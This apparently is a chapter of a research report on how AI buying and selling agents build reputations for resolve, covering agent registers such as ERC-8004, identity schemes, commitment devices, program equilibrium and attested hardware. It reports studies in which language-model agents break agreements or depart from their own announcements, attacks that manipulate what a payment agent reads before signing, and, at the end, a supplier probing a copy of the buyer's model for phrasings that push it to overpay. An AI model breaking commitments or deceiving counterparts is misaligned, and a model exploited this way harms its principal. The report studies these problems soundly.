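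A direct test would give suppliers' agents identical costs and prices but different records of the buyer. Some agents would read that the buyer had walked out in nine of its last ten price disputes, and others that it had given in nine times. In a single sale, an agent that could use the record would accept $4.40 from the buyer that usually walked out and hold out for $5.00 from the one that usually gave in. The test would also need a group with no record, to show what the agents do by habit, and a group whose record covered only the buyer's honesty in paying its bills.

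## Agent registers and identity checks

A supplier can use a record of walkouts only if it knows whose record it is. An owner can give an agent a new account in minutes and leave a bad record behind. Economists worked out how disposable names affect reputations long before AI agents could bargain. Several registers and identity schemes are now meant to make agents' names more reliable.

### Why a new name looks suspicious

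Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied online communities whose members can drop a name and return as strangers. In their model, members meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2 and leaves the partner with -1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can look up what any name has done.

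If names are permanent, cooperation is easy to sustain, because members can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. If members can change names freely, a cheat can gain the extra point and return under a new name with a clean record. Members could deter this by agreeing to all stop cooperating after any act of cheating, but then a single vandal or typing error would ruin the community.

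The alternative is to make newcomers pay dues. Newcomers cooperate, and established members cheat them some of the time. Suppose 10% of the members leave each round and newcomers replace them. If established members cheat newcomers with probability *q*, then a newcomer expects to earn less in a round than an established member does, by

0.9 × 2*q* + 0.1 × *q* = 1.9*q*.

A newcomer meets an established member 90% of the time and loses 2 when cheated, while an established member meets a newcomer 10% of the time and gains 1 by cheating. If established members cheat newcomers with probability *q*, a newcomer therefore earns 1.9*q* less per round than an established member. Someone who cheats now gains 1 and has a 90% chance of still being around to face these dues in the next round. The dues deter cheating if 0.9 × 1.9*q* is at least 1, which requires *q* to be at least about 58%. At that level,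 the community earns about 5% less than it would with full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community with occasional mistakes, no other arrangement does noticeably better. The dues have to fall on innocent newcomers too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

Friedman and Resnick treat reputation as a motive for good behaviour. In bargaining it is also a clue to what the other side is like, and cheap names distort that clue. Imagine a marketplace that 20 new glove buyers join every month. Twelve of them would walk out rather than pay $5.00 a box, and eight would give in. A supplier that expects a single sale should accept $4.40 from a newcomer, because most newcomers are firm. Now suppose that 30 established buyers gave in last month and have all taken new names, while the firm buyers have kept theirs. The supplier sees 50 new names, and the chance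 that any one of them belongs to a firm buyer is

12 / (20 + 30) = 24%.

The supplier should now hold out for $5.00 whenever it meets a new name, so a firm newcomer has to walk out to prove it is firm. For an order of 10,000 boxes, walking out costs the buyer $8,000 compared with a deal at $4.40, and the supplier loses $6,000 in profit. Both sides lose, whereas in Friedman and Resnick's model the established member gains something from the newcomer's dues.

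Once suppliers react like this, a buyer that gave in gains nothing by changing its name. If changing names takes even a little effort, only about four of the 30 would do it, because a fifth buyer doing so would lead suppliers to hold out again. An old name would itself become a good sign. That pattern would be less clear if buyers that had held firm also changed names, perhaps because some suppliers had stopped quoting them prices.

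The chain store example shows why a new name has to carry a weaker reputation than an old one. Suppose an ordinary incumbent could give way to a rival and then reopen under a new name that rivals would again think 10% likely to be stubborn. It would keep the same reputation and avoid the cost of a price war, so it would no longer be certain to fight the early rivals.

A marketplace could charge for names instead. Friedman and Resnick object that one fee can't suit everyone. The hospital group gains $6,000 each week a supplier wrongly thinks it is firm, so a $10 fee wouldn't stop it from changing names. A fee of several thousand dollars might, but it would keep out a clinic that buys 100 boxes a week and saves only $60 by getting the lower price.

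Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each marketplace. It uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature to certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone could sign a paper inside a sealed envelope by pressing through carbon paper. Other members never learn the person's real name, but they know the person can't return with a second certified pseudonym. People choose these identifiers voluntarily because anyone using an ordinary pseudonym attracts suspicion.

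### An open register for agents

*ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft in August 2025. They wanted agents from different organisations to be able to find and judge one another without any earlier relationship. Anyone can register, and nobody checks who they are.

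The standard has three registers. The identity register gives each agent a number and points to a file that describes what it does and how to reach it. The reputation register collects ratings from those who have dealt with the agent. The validation register is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the task or by hardware that can prove which program ran.

In the revised specification of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so anyone who buys the token also gets the ratings. A company could buy an agent with a long record of standing firm and then tell it to accept any price. The number is at most a stable account, in the sense used for the glove buyer, and guarantees nothing about the model or the principal behind it. In the developers' public discussion, one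 participant asked whether there was any way to ensure that agents behave consistently.

The contracts, the programs that run the registers, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. In October, *AgentValve* (2026) still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard. It has attracted a huge number of registrations, but far fewer working agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

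| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers who seem to be acting together | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings if those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
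| Typical cost of pushing an agent's average above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The contract stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from another wallet. Ratings also have no common scale. Some reviewers use 0 to 5, others use 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. Because the contract takes a simple average and allows enormous numbers, one rating can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about -155,000 would bring its average to zero.

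The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain than the rest. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source. The flagged groups could include unrelated people who bought their currency from the same exchange, although many of the groups also gave identical scores and labels to long lists of agents.

Registrations had multiplied to about 2.36 million by the start of December 2026, across a larger set of blockchains, according to *rating changes*, a live count by the data company ASPERN. Of the 236,802 agents that had any ratings, 92% had only one rater, and ten addresses had written 34% of all ratings. When the company tested 2,088 of the servers behind the agents, 279 responded successfully.

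Few registered agents seem to handle ordinary purchases, such as buying gloves. Xiong and colleagues classified the agents with usable descriptions by the services they advertised. Two thirds offered trading or other financial services in cryptocurrency, while payments and commerce made up at most 1.3% on any of the three blockchains.

### When a good name is worth cashing in

Even accurate ratings may not keep an agent honest. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that attracts more business as its reputation improves. The agent earns a fee on the money customers entrust to it. It can also steal part of that money once and start again with a poor reputation.

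Ignoring some smaller costs, the immediate gain from stealing, compared with staying honest, is

(θ − *f* − κ<sub>S</sub>) × *v* − κ<sub>R</sub>.

Here *v* is the amount entrusted to the agent, θ is the share it can steal and *f* is the share it earns honestly as a fee. The agent may also have to deposit a stake, which it forfeits for misconduct, and κ<sub>S</sub> is that stake as a share of *v*. κ<sub>R</sub> is the fixed cost of starting again.

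Suppose the agent can steal 30% of what it handles, earns a 5% fee and would pay 10 to start again, with all amounts in thousands of dollars:

| Amount entrusted | Stake | Immediate gain from stealing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | -5 |
| 100 | none | +15 |
| 100 | 20% | -5 |

An agent with a modest reputation has no immediate reason to steal, but a better reputation brings it enough business to make theft tempting, and the stake removes that temptation.

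This comparison leaves out the income the agent loses later. Suppose an honest agent would go on handling 100 a month, while a new name would attract only 2. If the agent values next month's income at 90% of this month's, its fees from staying honest are worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 in total. Stealing brings in 30, minus 10 to start again, and the new name is worth about 1, for a total of about 21. The agent therefore stays honest, even though stealing would gain it 15 immediately.

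A less patient agent, which values next month's income at 70% of this month's, expects about 17 from honesty and 20 from stealing, so it steals. With only 20 entrusted to it, the same agent would stay honest. Gatta and colleagues find that when reputations change slowly and there is no stake, a better reputation makes stealing more tempting if

θ × (1 − β) > *f*,

where β is the value the agent puts on next month's income relative to this month's. For the patient agent the left side is 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 fee, so a better reputation makes it more reliable. For the impatient agent the left side is 0.09.

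The result also depends on how customers treat a new name. If the new name immediately attracted 100 a month, an agent could steal every month and earn 20 each time, instead of the 5 it would earn honestly. Distrust of newcomers prevents this, as in Friedman and Resnick's model.

Gatta and colleagues compared an agent that has to start again under a new name with one that can keep its damaged name and part of its track record. In their simulations, the agent that had to start again generally found stealing worthwhile in fewer situations, because it lost more. A register should therefore attach misconduct clearly to the name the agent used. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension of ERC-8004, would link an agent's registrations on several blockchains to one account. A penalty would stay with that account even if the owner removed the registration that led to it. The owner could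 still abandon the whole account, unless something tied it to a person or a firm.

Stakes have drawbacks too. An honest agent has to lock up money it could have used elsewhere, and in the model a larger stake makes honest agents put less effort into their work. Someone must also decide when an agent has misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to deposits partly because members of online communities often distrust a central judge.

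The model is about honesty, and the temptation it describes doesn't apply well to resolve. Customers hand over more money to someone with a better reputation for honesty, so there is more to steal, but suppliers don't entrust anything extra to the hospital group when its reputation for resolve improves. The group saves $2,000 by paying $5.00 once instead of walking out, whatever suppliers think of it. But the stronger its reputation, the more future savings it risks by giving in. An ordinary stake wouldn't help either, because the group is entitled to pay $5.00 and wouldn't forfeit a deposit for doing so.

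### Tying an agent to someone accountable

The other approach is to connect an agent's name to a person or organisation that can't easily disappear. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, took over the Agent Name Service (3BL Media, *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring*, 2026). The service is a standard that ties an agent to an internet domain its operator has shown it controls, so a glove supplier could check that an agent belongs to the hospital group's website.

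According to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), outsiders can verify the link between an agent and its domain name with certificates and a public log. Agent names also include a version, which could help a supplier notice that a new agent has replaced the one it knew, provided that the operator updates the version honestly. All seven documents of the ANS specification were still drafts in November.

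A well-known domain is valuable and hard to replace, but an unknown one costs a few dollars a year. The scheme is therefore more useful to a hospital group that wants suppliers to recognise it than to suppliers trying to catch a buyer that wants to hide. Rival proposals are also based on domain names, and CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out the domain industry's commercial interest in them. GoDaddy, which sells domains, first published the Agent Name Service's code.

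In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a different kind of identifier, attached to an individual instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with an instance could use its ID to find out, for example, which safety certifications the system has or whom to contact if it malfunctions. In 2025 Chan and another group of colleagues described such IDs as part of a broader "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agents that would help trace actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and remedy harm.

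An instance's ID by itself would be of little use to the glove supplier, since the same instance won't return next week. It becomes useful if the supplier can use it to identify the hospital group or the model version. It could also help an investigator work out which of many identical copies made a particular offer.

Authenticated delegation, which Tobin South and colleagues proposed in 2025, focuses on the link between agent and principal. It builds on the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another and give apps limited access to their accounts. The agent would carry credentials that identify it and its user, and a token that records what the user has authorised it to do. A supplier could then check that the hospital group had sent this agent to buy gloves.

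What the token reveals affects bargaining. If it shows a spending limit of $4.40 a box, the supplier has some evidence that the agent can't pay more, although the group could issue a new token an hour later. If it shows a limit of $5.10, the supplier has good reason to ask for $5.10. A buyer would want to prove that its agent has authority without revealing the spending limit.

Payment companies need similar checks because they must decide whether to let an agent spend a customer's money. They often call this "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, approved shopping agents sign their requests to merchants. A merchant can then tell them from malicious bots and may be able to recognise the customer they represent. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced earlier that year, gives registered agents special payment credentials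 that work within limits the customer sets. These checks matter most when a customer is ready to pay, after any negotiation has ended.

Official standards are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on a concept paper about how organisations could identify AI agents and control what they are allowed to do. Such standards would help the hospital group keep track of its own agents, which is a different problem from helping a supplier judge them.

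The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | What the name is tied to | What it records | Cost to privacy and open entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | An account that the owner can sell | Descriptions and ratings | Open to all, but ratings are public and permanent |
| Agent Name Service | An account under a domain | Registrations and versions | Small fee; the domain often reveals the firm |
| IDs for AI systems | One instance, with links to its system and operator | Certifications, contacts and possibly incidents | Depends on what the operator discloses |
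| Authenticated delegation | A principal and its agent | What the agent may do | The other side may learn who the principal is |
| Payment-network checks | An approved agent and a paying customer | Approvals and payments | The network sees purchases and can exclude agents |
| Once-in-a-lifetime identifiers | One principal per marketplace, under a pseudonym | Whatever the marketplace publishes | Hides names, but someone must check each person once |

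None of them determines how the agent will behave. Conversely, Zhao and Zhao test whether an agent keeps to the identity its owner gave it, and they note that this doesn't authenticate the principal.

For resolve, the last row of the table is the most attractive in principle. A buyer that gave in couldn't come back as a stranger, and a buyer that held firm wouldn't have to reveal publicly what it buys. But if a buyer uses one permanent name for all its negotiations, giving in once will weaken it in the others, as happened to the dealer with two rugs. Friedman and Resnick note that the designer has to choose how broad a marketplace each identifier covers. Separate pseudonyms for gloves and syringes would limit the damage to one product, but the group would have to earn its reputation twice.

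### Who is bound by the deal

The law already ties most agents to their principals. Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A federal law passed in 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. AI agents are not legal persons, so they can't be parties to the contract.

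Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars. The case concerned a misleading statement rather than a negotiated contract, but the principle is similar.

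The law is less clear when an agent ignores its instructions. Suppose the hospital group forbids its agent to pay more than $4.40 and the agent accepts $5.00. The supplier couldn't see the instruction and had no reason to doubt the agent's authority, so the group would probably have to honour the deal. It might not have to if the price was so absurd that the supplier must have known it was a mistake. In 2020 Singapore's highest court looked at what a programmer had known when writing trading software, and let stand trades made at about 250 times the market rate.

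Under the law, the hospital group therefore bears the cost when its weak agent makes an ordinary bad bargain, and the agent's developer usually pays nothing.

Legal responsibility helps less with the record. A contract at $5.00 leaves documents that a court can examine, but nobody needs to document a refusal to buy at that price, because it creates no obligation.

### A record of refusals

None of these schemes is designed to record who held firm in a negotiation. Xiong and colleagues found various labels on ERC-8004 ratings, including trust, uptime, success rate, response time and revenue, but they list none for holding to a price. The register stores ratings and links to other files, while the offers and counteroffers stay in the two sides' private messages.

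Earlier versions of ERC-8004 would have recorded almost no walkouts. When an agent accepted a task, it was supposed to authorise the client to rate it. An agent that walked away from a negotiation would have accepted no task, so the other side would not have been authorised to rate it. In the live version, anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it, which allows reports of walkouts but also makes fake ones easier to post.

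A rating may also count a sensible refusal as a failure. Suppose the hospital group's agent completes eight purchases and gets 100 for each, then walks out of two negotiations and gets 0 for both. Its average is 80, while an agent that pays whatever suppliers ask could average 100. An agent that deals only with those rated above 90, the threshold Xiong and colleagues used in their tests, would avoid the hospital group's agent and accept the one that pays any price. ERC-8004 lets anyone attach a response to a rating, so the group could explain that the supplier had demanded $5.00, but the explanation wouldn't change the average.

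Requiring proof of an interaction would help prevent fake ratings but make this problem worse. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment or a confirmed task. That is a good test of whether a customer used a service, but a walkout involves no payment and probably no completed task. A register that required such proof would therefore contain only negotiations that ended in agreement.

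A buyer could offer other evidence. The hospital group might publish the supplier's signed final offer of $5.00 and a receipt showing that it bought the same gloves elsewhere for $5.20. Together, these would show that it gave up $2,000 to stand firm. An accomplice could fake this evidence by making a sham offer and quietly refunding the later payment. *AgentValve* suggests a partial answer. It limits how much honest agents are willing to entrust to any part of a network, and a cheat can't raise that limit by adding fake accounts. A supplier could similarly give weight only to walkouts reported by suppliers it already trusts.

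Those suppliers have little reason to report walkouts, since complaints, like gossip, would strengthen the buyer's reputation for resolve. The buyer would gladly publish its own walkouts and leave out the weeks when it paid. A blockchain wouldn't fill those gaps, because it only prevents people from deleting entries already recorded.

A marketplace that carries the messages could solve much of this problem. For each verified principal, it could count how often the buyer called a price final, how often the supplier then refused that price, and how often the buyer then paid more. These counts would not reveal prices or products. A buyer couldn't leave out the times it backed down, and a supplier meeting a new agent could see how often that agent's principal had stuck to its final offers.

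## Devices that bind a negotiator in advance

A record of kept and broken final offers is no help with a buyer that has never made one. Thomas Schelling, whose argument about linked commitments came up in the case of states, also described how a negotiator with no past can make a threat believable by giving up the power to retreat. In the standard illustration, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one of them throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

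If the hospital group could prove to a new supplier that it could not pay more than $4.40 a box, the supplier would have to choose between a profit of $6,000 and nothing, so it would accept. The group would be $8,000 better off than if it had bought elsewhere, and it would not have to spend $2,000 on a walkout first. In the chain store game, an incumbent that could prove it was bound to fight would keep out all 20 rivals and earn 40, compared with 34 for one that relied on rivals' 10% suspicion that it was bound to fight.

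A binding device substitutes for the record, lasting name and predictable character that a reputation needs, but the other side has to know about it in time. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who throws away the steering wheel without the other driver seeing only makes a crash more likely.

### Automated nuclear threats

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether a threat is more believable when a machine is set to carry it out. Firing a nuclear weapon at a nuclear-armed country could be suicidal, so a leader who threatens it may well back down at the last moment, while a computer programmed to launch would not weigh the consequences.

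Their scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns the alliance not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Participants first read a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one at Britain and other European countries if NATO crossed this line. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

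Explicit threats worked better than vague ones on the public and on members of parliament (MPs) alike. In the first survey, 35% of participants thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat. The added effect of automation was less consistent:

| | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | British MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
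| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect |
| Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect |

The first survey included a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left it out of the later versions because a real system might include an override.

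The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not a machine was in control, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. The difference was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, so this is modest evidence that automation strengthens a threat.

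Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real opponent would often have to guess at these facts. The Soviet Union's Cold War system, Dead Hand, was only partly automatic. If it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership, it passed the decision to an officer in a bunker.

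Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results don't justify building such systems. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a computer error and didn't pass it on. With an automatic launcher, no one would have been there to make that judgment. Hackers could also set one off, and its speed might leave people no time to correct a mistake. The explicit threats also had a political drawback, because they made the British public keener on military spending and less keen on nuclear disarmament than the vague warning did.

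A glove buyer bound to a price limit runs a smaller version of the same risk. If a shortage pushed the price everywhere to $9.00 and nobody could lift the buyer's $4.40 limit, the hospitals would be left without gloves.

### Promises without a device

An AI agent can announce that it is bound, but its word is weak evidence. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and two colleagues, 2026) introduces *ContractSim*, a test in which language models negotiated catering contracts and then had to carry them out over several weeks. The models broke agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of runs, even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling them not to break agreements, or penalizing them for it, cut this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but they then earned noticeably less.

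In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models write down a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. When agents departed from their announcements, they had usually planned to. The same model could be completely honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as mere talk, which created differences in earnings as early as the first round. A supplier's agent that treats announcements as binding could therefore lose money to a buyer's agent that doesn't.

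Some promises are beyond an agent's power to keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise to do something later when nothing will restart them. For example, an agent buying gloves might threaten to stop ordering next month, but its instance will be gone by then. Unless it leaves an instruction in a scheduler or some other system, whether the threat is carried out depends on what its owner tells the next instance.

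These experiments mostly concern honesty. But carrying out a threat, like keeping an unprofitable promise, leaves an agent worse off than backing out would, so there is little reason to expect agents to be more reliable about threats.

### Programs that read each other

Software can do better than an announcement if the other side can inspect it. In Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, the players of a game submit programs to act for them, and each program can read the other. Suppose both submit this one:

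*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, two copies of this program earn 2 each. If one player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects and that player earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. The players cooperate even though they play only once and know nothing about each other's past.

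Tennenholtz proved the much broader result that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but applies to games played only once.

This allows too many outcomes in the glove negotiation. Both sides could submit a program that trades at $4.40 with a copy of itself and refuses to trade with anything else. The same approach would work at $5.00, or at any other price between the supplier's cost of $3.80 and the hospital group's alternative of $5.20. Programs that read each other can prevent cheating on an agreed price, but the parties still have to choose that price.

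Tennenholtz's program is also brittle. If one programmer renames a variable, the two programs are no longer identical and both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead describes a kind of program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that two such programs cooperate as long as they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to need the other's decision first. The result rests on Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. The theorem applies because a proof that both programs cooperate would cause both to cooperate. Critch and colleagues warn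 that the outcomes of such games are often counterintuitive, even with only two short programs.

A third approach is to run the other program and see what it does. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the problem with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what the other program would do against it. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that such programs have the advantage of responding in the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, even if their code differs.

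### Language models as readers

Until recently, this was almost entirely theoretical. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code, in which the top three entrants ignored that code and played randomly.

Language models are better at predicting what a program will do from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models probably do better, but programs that acted partly at random were harder to judge, and a dishonest opponent could write misleading code.

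Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs and revise them over ten rounds. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the agents relied increasingly on what the opponent had done before.

Glass had nine players each write a strategy in ordinary language instead of code. For each pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided whether the first player would share a sum of money with the second or take it all. The winning strategy shared only with those that would share with it. The strategy that always took everything came last, because only the one that always shared would share with it.

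That result doesn't apply to bargaining over gloves, where the best response to firmness is to concede. A supplier who reads that the buyer will never pay more than $4.40 should accept $4.40.

The documents in Glass's game were binding because the model that decided each round had to apply them. A buyer's published strategy is not binding unless the supplier can check that the buyer's agent follows it.

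### What attested hardware can prove

Attestation is meant to supply that check. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains. When the program loads, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of its code. It then signs a statement containing the fingerprint, using a key the owner can't reach. An outsider who has the published code can compute its fingerprint and compare the two.

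Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a particular safety filter, while keeping the agent private. They tried altering the filter, the signed statement and the reply, and the check detected every change. Replies took about a third longer, and the server cost 19 cents an hour instead of about one cent.

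The hospital group could use the same design for a price limit. A short public program would stand between its AI model and the supplier and block any acceptance above $4.40, however persuasive the supplier was. Jin and colleagues warn that proving a filter ran does not prove safety, since one of the filters they tested recognised only 54% of unsafe content. A price is much easier to check than unsafe content, provided the agents make offers in a fixed format rather than in free conversation.

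Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a layer that checks each message against the rules of a negotiation before the other side receives it. The layer made results more uniform with both of the models they tested, but the two models still behaved differently from each other. In an auction where bidders do best to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, one model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one. The price filter has the same limitation. It prevents the agent from exceeding $4.40, but the agent's behavior below that price still depends on the model.

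Liang and Xu suggest that simpler limits companies already use, such as a maximum number of rounds or an automatic profit check, could also act as commitments. They haven't tested this, and the other side would again have to know about the limit.

Attesting the whole agent is less informative than attesting a short filter. A supplier might learn exactly which model and instructions were running, but nobody can tell from billions of weights whether the model would give way to a new argument. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) makes the related point that verified hardware is not enough and that agents would also need proof of their capabilities. If the instructions are secret, the supplier learns even less. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that when an agent's code is private, attestation can show that something ran correctly but can't by itself show that the code has any particular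 property.

The greater weakness is that the filter doesn't bind the agent's owner. If the supplier refused $4.40, the hospital group could get around the commitment by starting a second agent without the filter or having its purchasing manager call the supplier.

A deposit could bind the group itself, if the group forfeits the money when it buys this week's gloves from the supplier at more than $4.40 by any route. The deposit must be about $8,000 to rule out every price above $4.40, because the group would save nearly that much by paying slightly over $4.40 instead of taking its alternative. A deposit of just over $2,000 would stop the group from paying $5.00, which saves it only $2,000, but the supplier could still ask for $4.90, which saves it $3,000. Whoever holds the deposit must also be able to see what the group pays, because both sides would gain by hiding a deal at $4.90.

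Without such a deposit, the supplier has to judge whether the group is likely to bypass its own filter. The best evidence would be what the group did after earlier refusals, so the device would still depend partly on the group's reputation. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes certifying both which code an agent is running and whether its observed actions stay within the limits of its authorised job. Certifying a negotiator's actions in this way would amount to a trustworthy record of its past conduct.

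### Spending mandates and provable deletion

Payment systems can also enforce a limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, gained a mode for unattended purchases in April 2026. The customer signs an open mandate that sets out what the agent may buy and on what terms. When the agent finds a purchase, it signs a closed mandate for that exact order. The seller and the companies handling the payment each check the signatures and confirm that the order is within the customer's limits. The format can reveal some details and hide others, so a buyer could in principle prove its price limit without disclosing its whole budget.

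A valid mandate doesn't guarantee that the agent understood what it was buying. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) identified 48 threats to AP2, eight of them serious in at least one type of system, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. Many work by manipulating what the agent reads before it signs. A glove supplier could respect a limit of $4.40 a box but put fewer gloves in each box. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which examines AP2 and three similar systems, likewise concludes that checking individual messages is not enough, because the authorisation, payment and service have to match throughout.

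As a commitment, a mandate has the same weakness as the price filter, because the hospital group can sign a new one. A mandate also sets only a maximum price, so an agent authorised to pay up to $4.40 may pay the full amount to a supplier that would have accepted $4.10.

Sealed hardware can also prove that an agent has forgotten something, which can help a bargainer whom the other side would otherwise wear down. Schlegel and Sun discuss one-time programs, which run once and then erase their secrets. Their main example is the sale of information. A buyer wants to examine a secret before paying for it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. An agent in sealed hardware could examine the secret and provably erase it if the buyer decided not to buy.

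The glove negotiators could find out whether a deal was possible by each giving their limit to a program in sealed hardware, which would announce a price if the limits overlapped and otherwise erase them. Neither side would learn the other's limit from a failed negotiation. Both would still have reason to misstate their limits to get a better price, as they do in ordinary bargaining.

Proof of deletion covers only what happened inside the hardware. The owner may have copied the information before it went in, and the other side may have kept its own messages. Researchers have also extracted secrets from sealed hardware by studying its timing and its pattern of memory use. An agent that has forgotten an offer is still the same model with the same habits, so the supplier can't learn from the deletion of last week's conversation whether this week's instance will hold at $4.40.

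### When the other side has a copy

A supplier may not need any proof from the hospital group if it can test the group's model. Many firms negotiate with models that anyone can use for a small fee. A supplier that knows which model the group has chosen can set up its own copy, play the seller and see how the copy responds, which it couldn't do with a human negotiator.

A buyer that really is firm can use this as a cheap substitute for a reputation. Suppose the supplier expects to make one sale and will hold out for $5.00 only if the buyer is more likely than not to give in. If the copy had a 50% chance of giving in each time, it would refuse five times in a row only 3% of the time. Five refusals in rehearsal would be good evidence that the supplier should accept $4.40, and they would cost the hospital group nothing. The supplier learned much the same thing from last week's walkout, but that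 cost the group $2,000.

The rehearsal is reliable only to the extent that the copy behaves like the group's agent. The supplier doesn't know the group's instructions, which may matter more than the model, or whether a filter blocks high prices. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, extend the theory of programs that read each other to cases where a player can only question the other side's model or knows only which family it belongs to. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information led to more cooperation, which they regard as a danger when the agents are supposed to be checking on one another. The experiments don't show how partial information affects firmness in negotiations where one side's gain is largely the other's loss.

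Rehearsals also help a supplier find the buyer's weak points. Suppose one in 500 ways of phrasing a demand reliably persuades the model to pay $5.00. A supplier that tries 1,000 phrasings on its own copy of the model has an 86% chance of finding at least one that works, which it can then use in its first real message. The buyer could reduce the earlier danger of repeated attempts by keeping a record of them, but these attempts take place on the supplier's computers, so the buyer has nothing to record.

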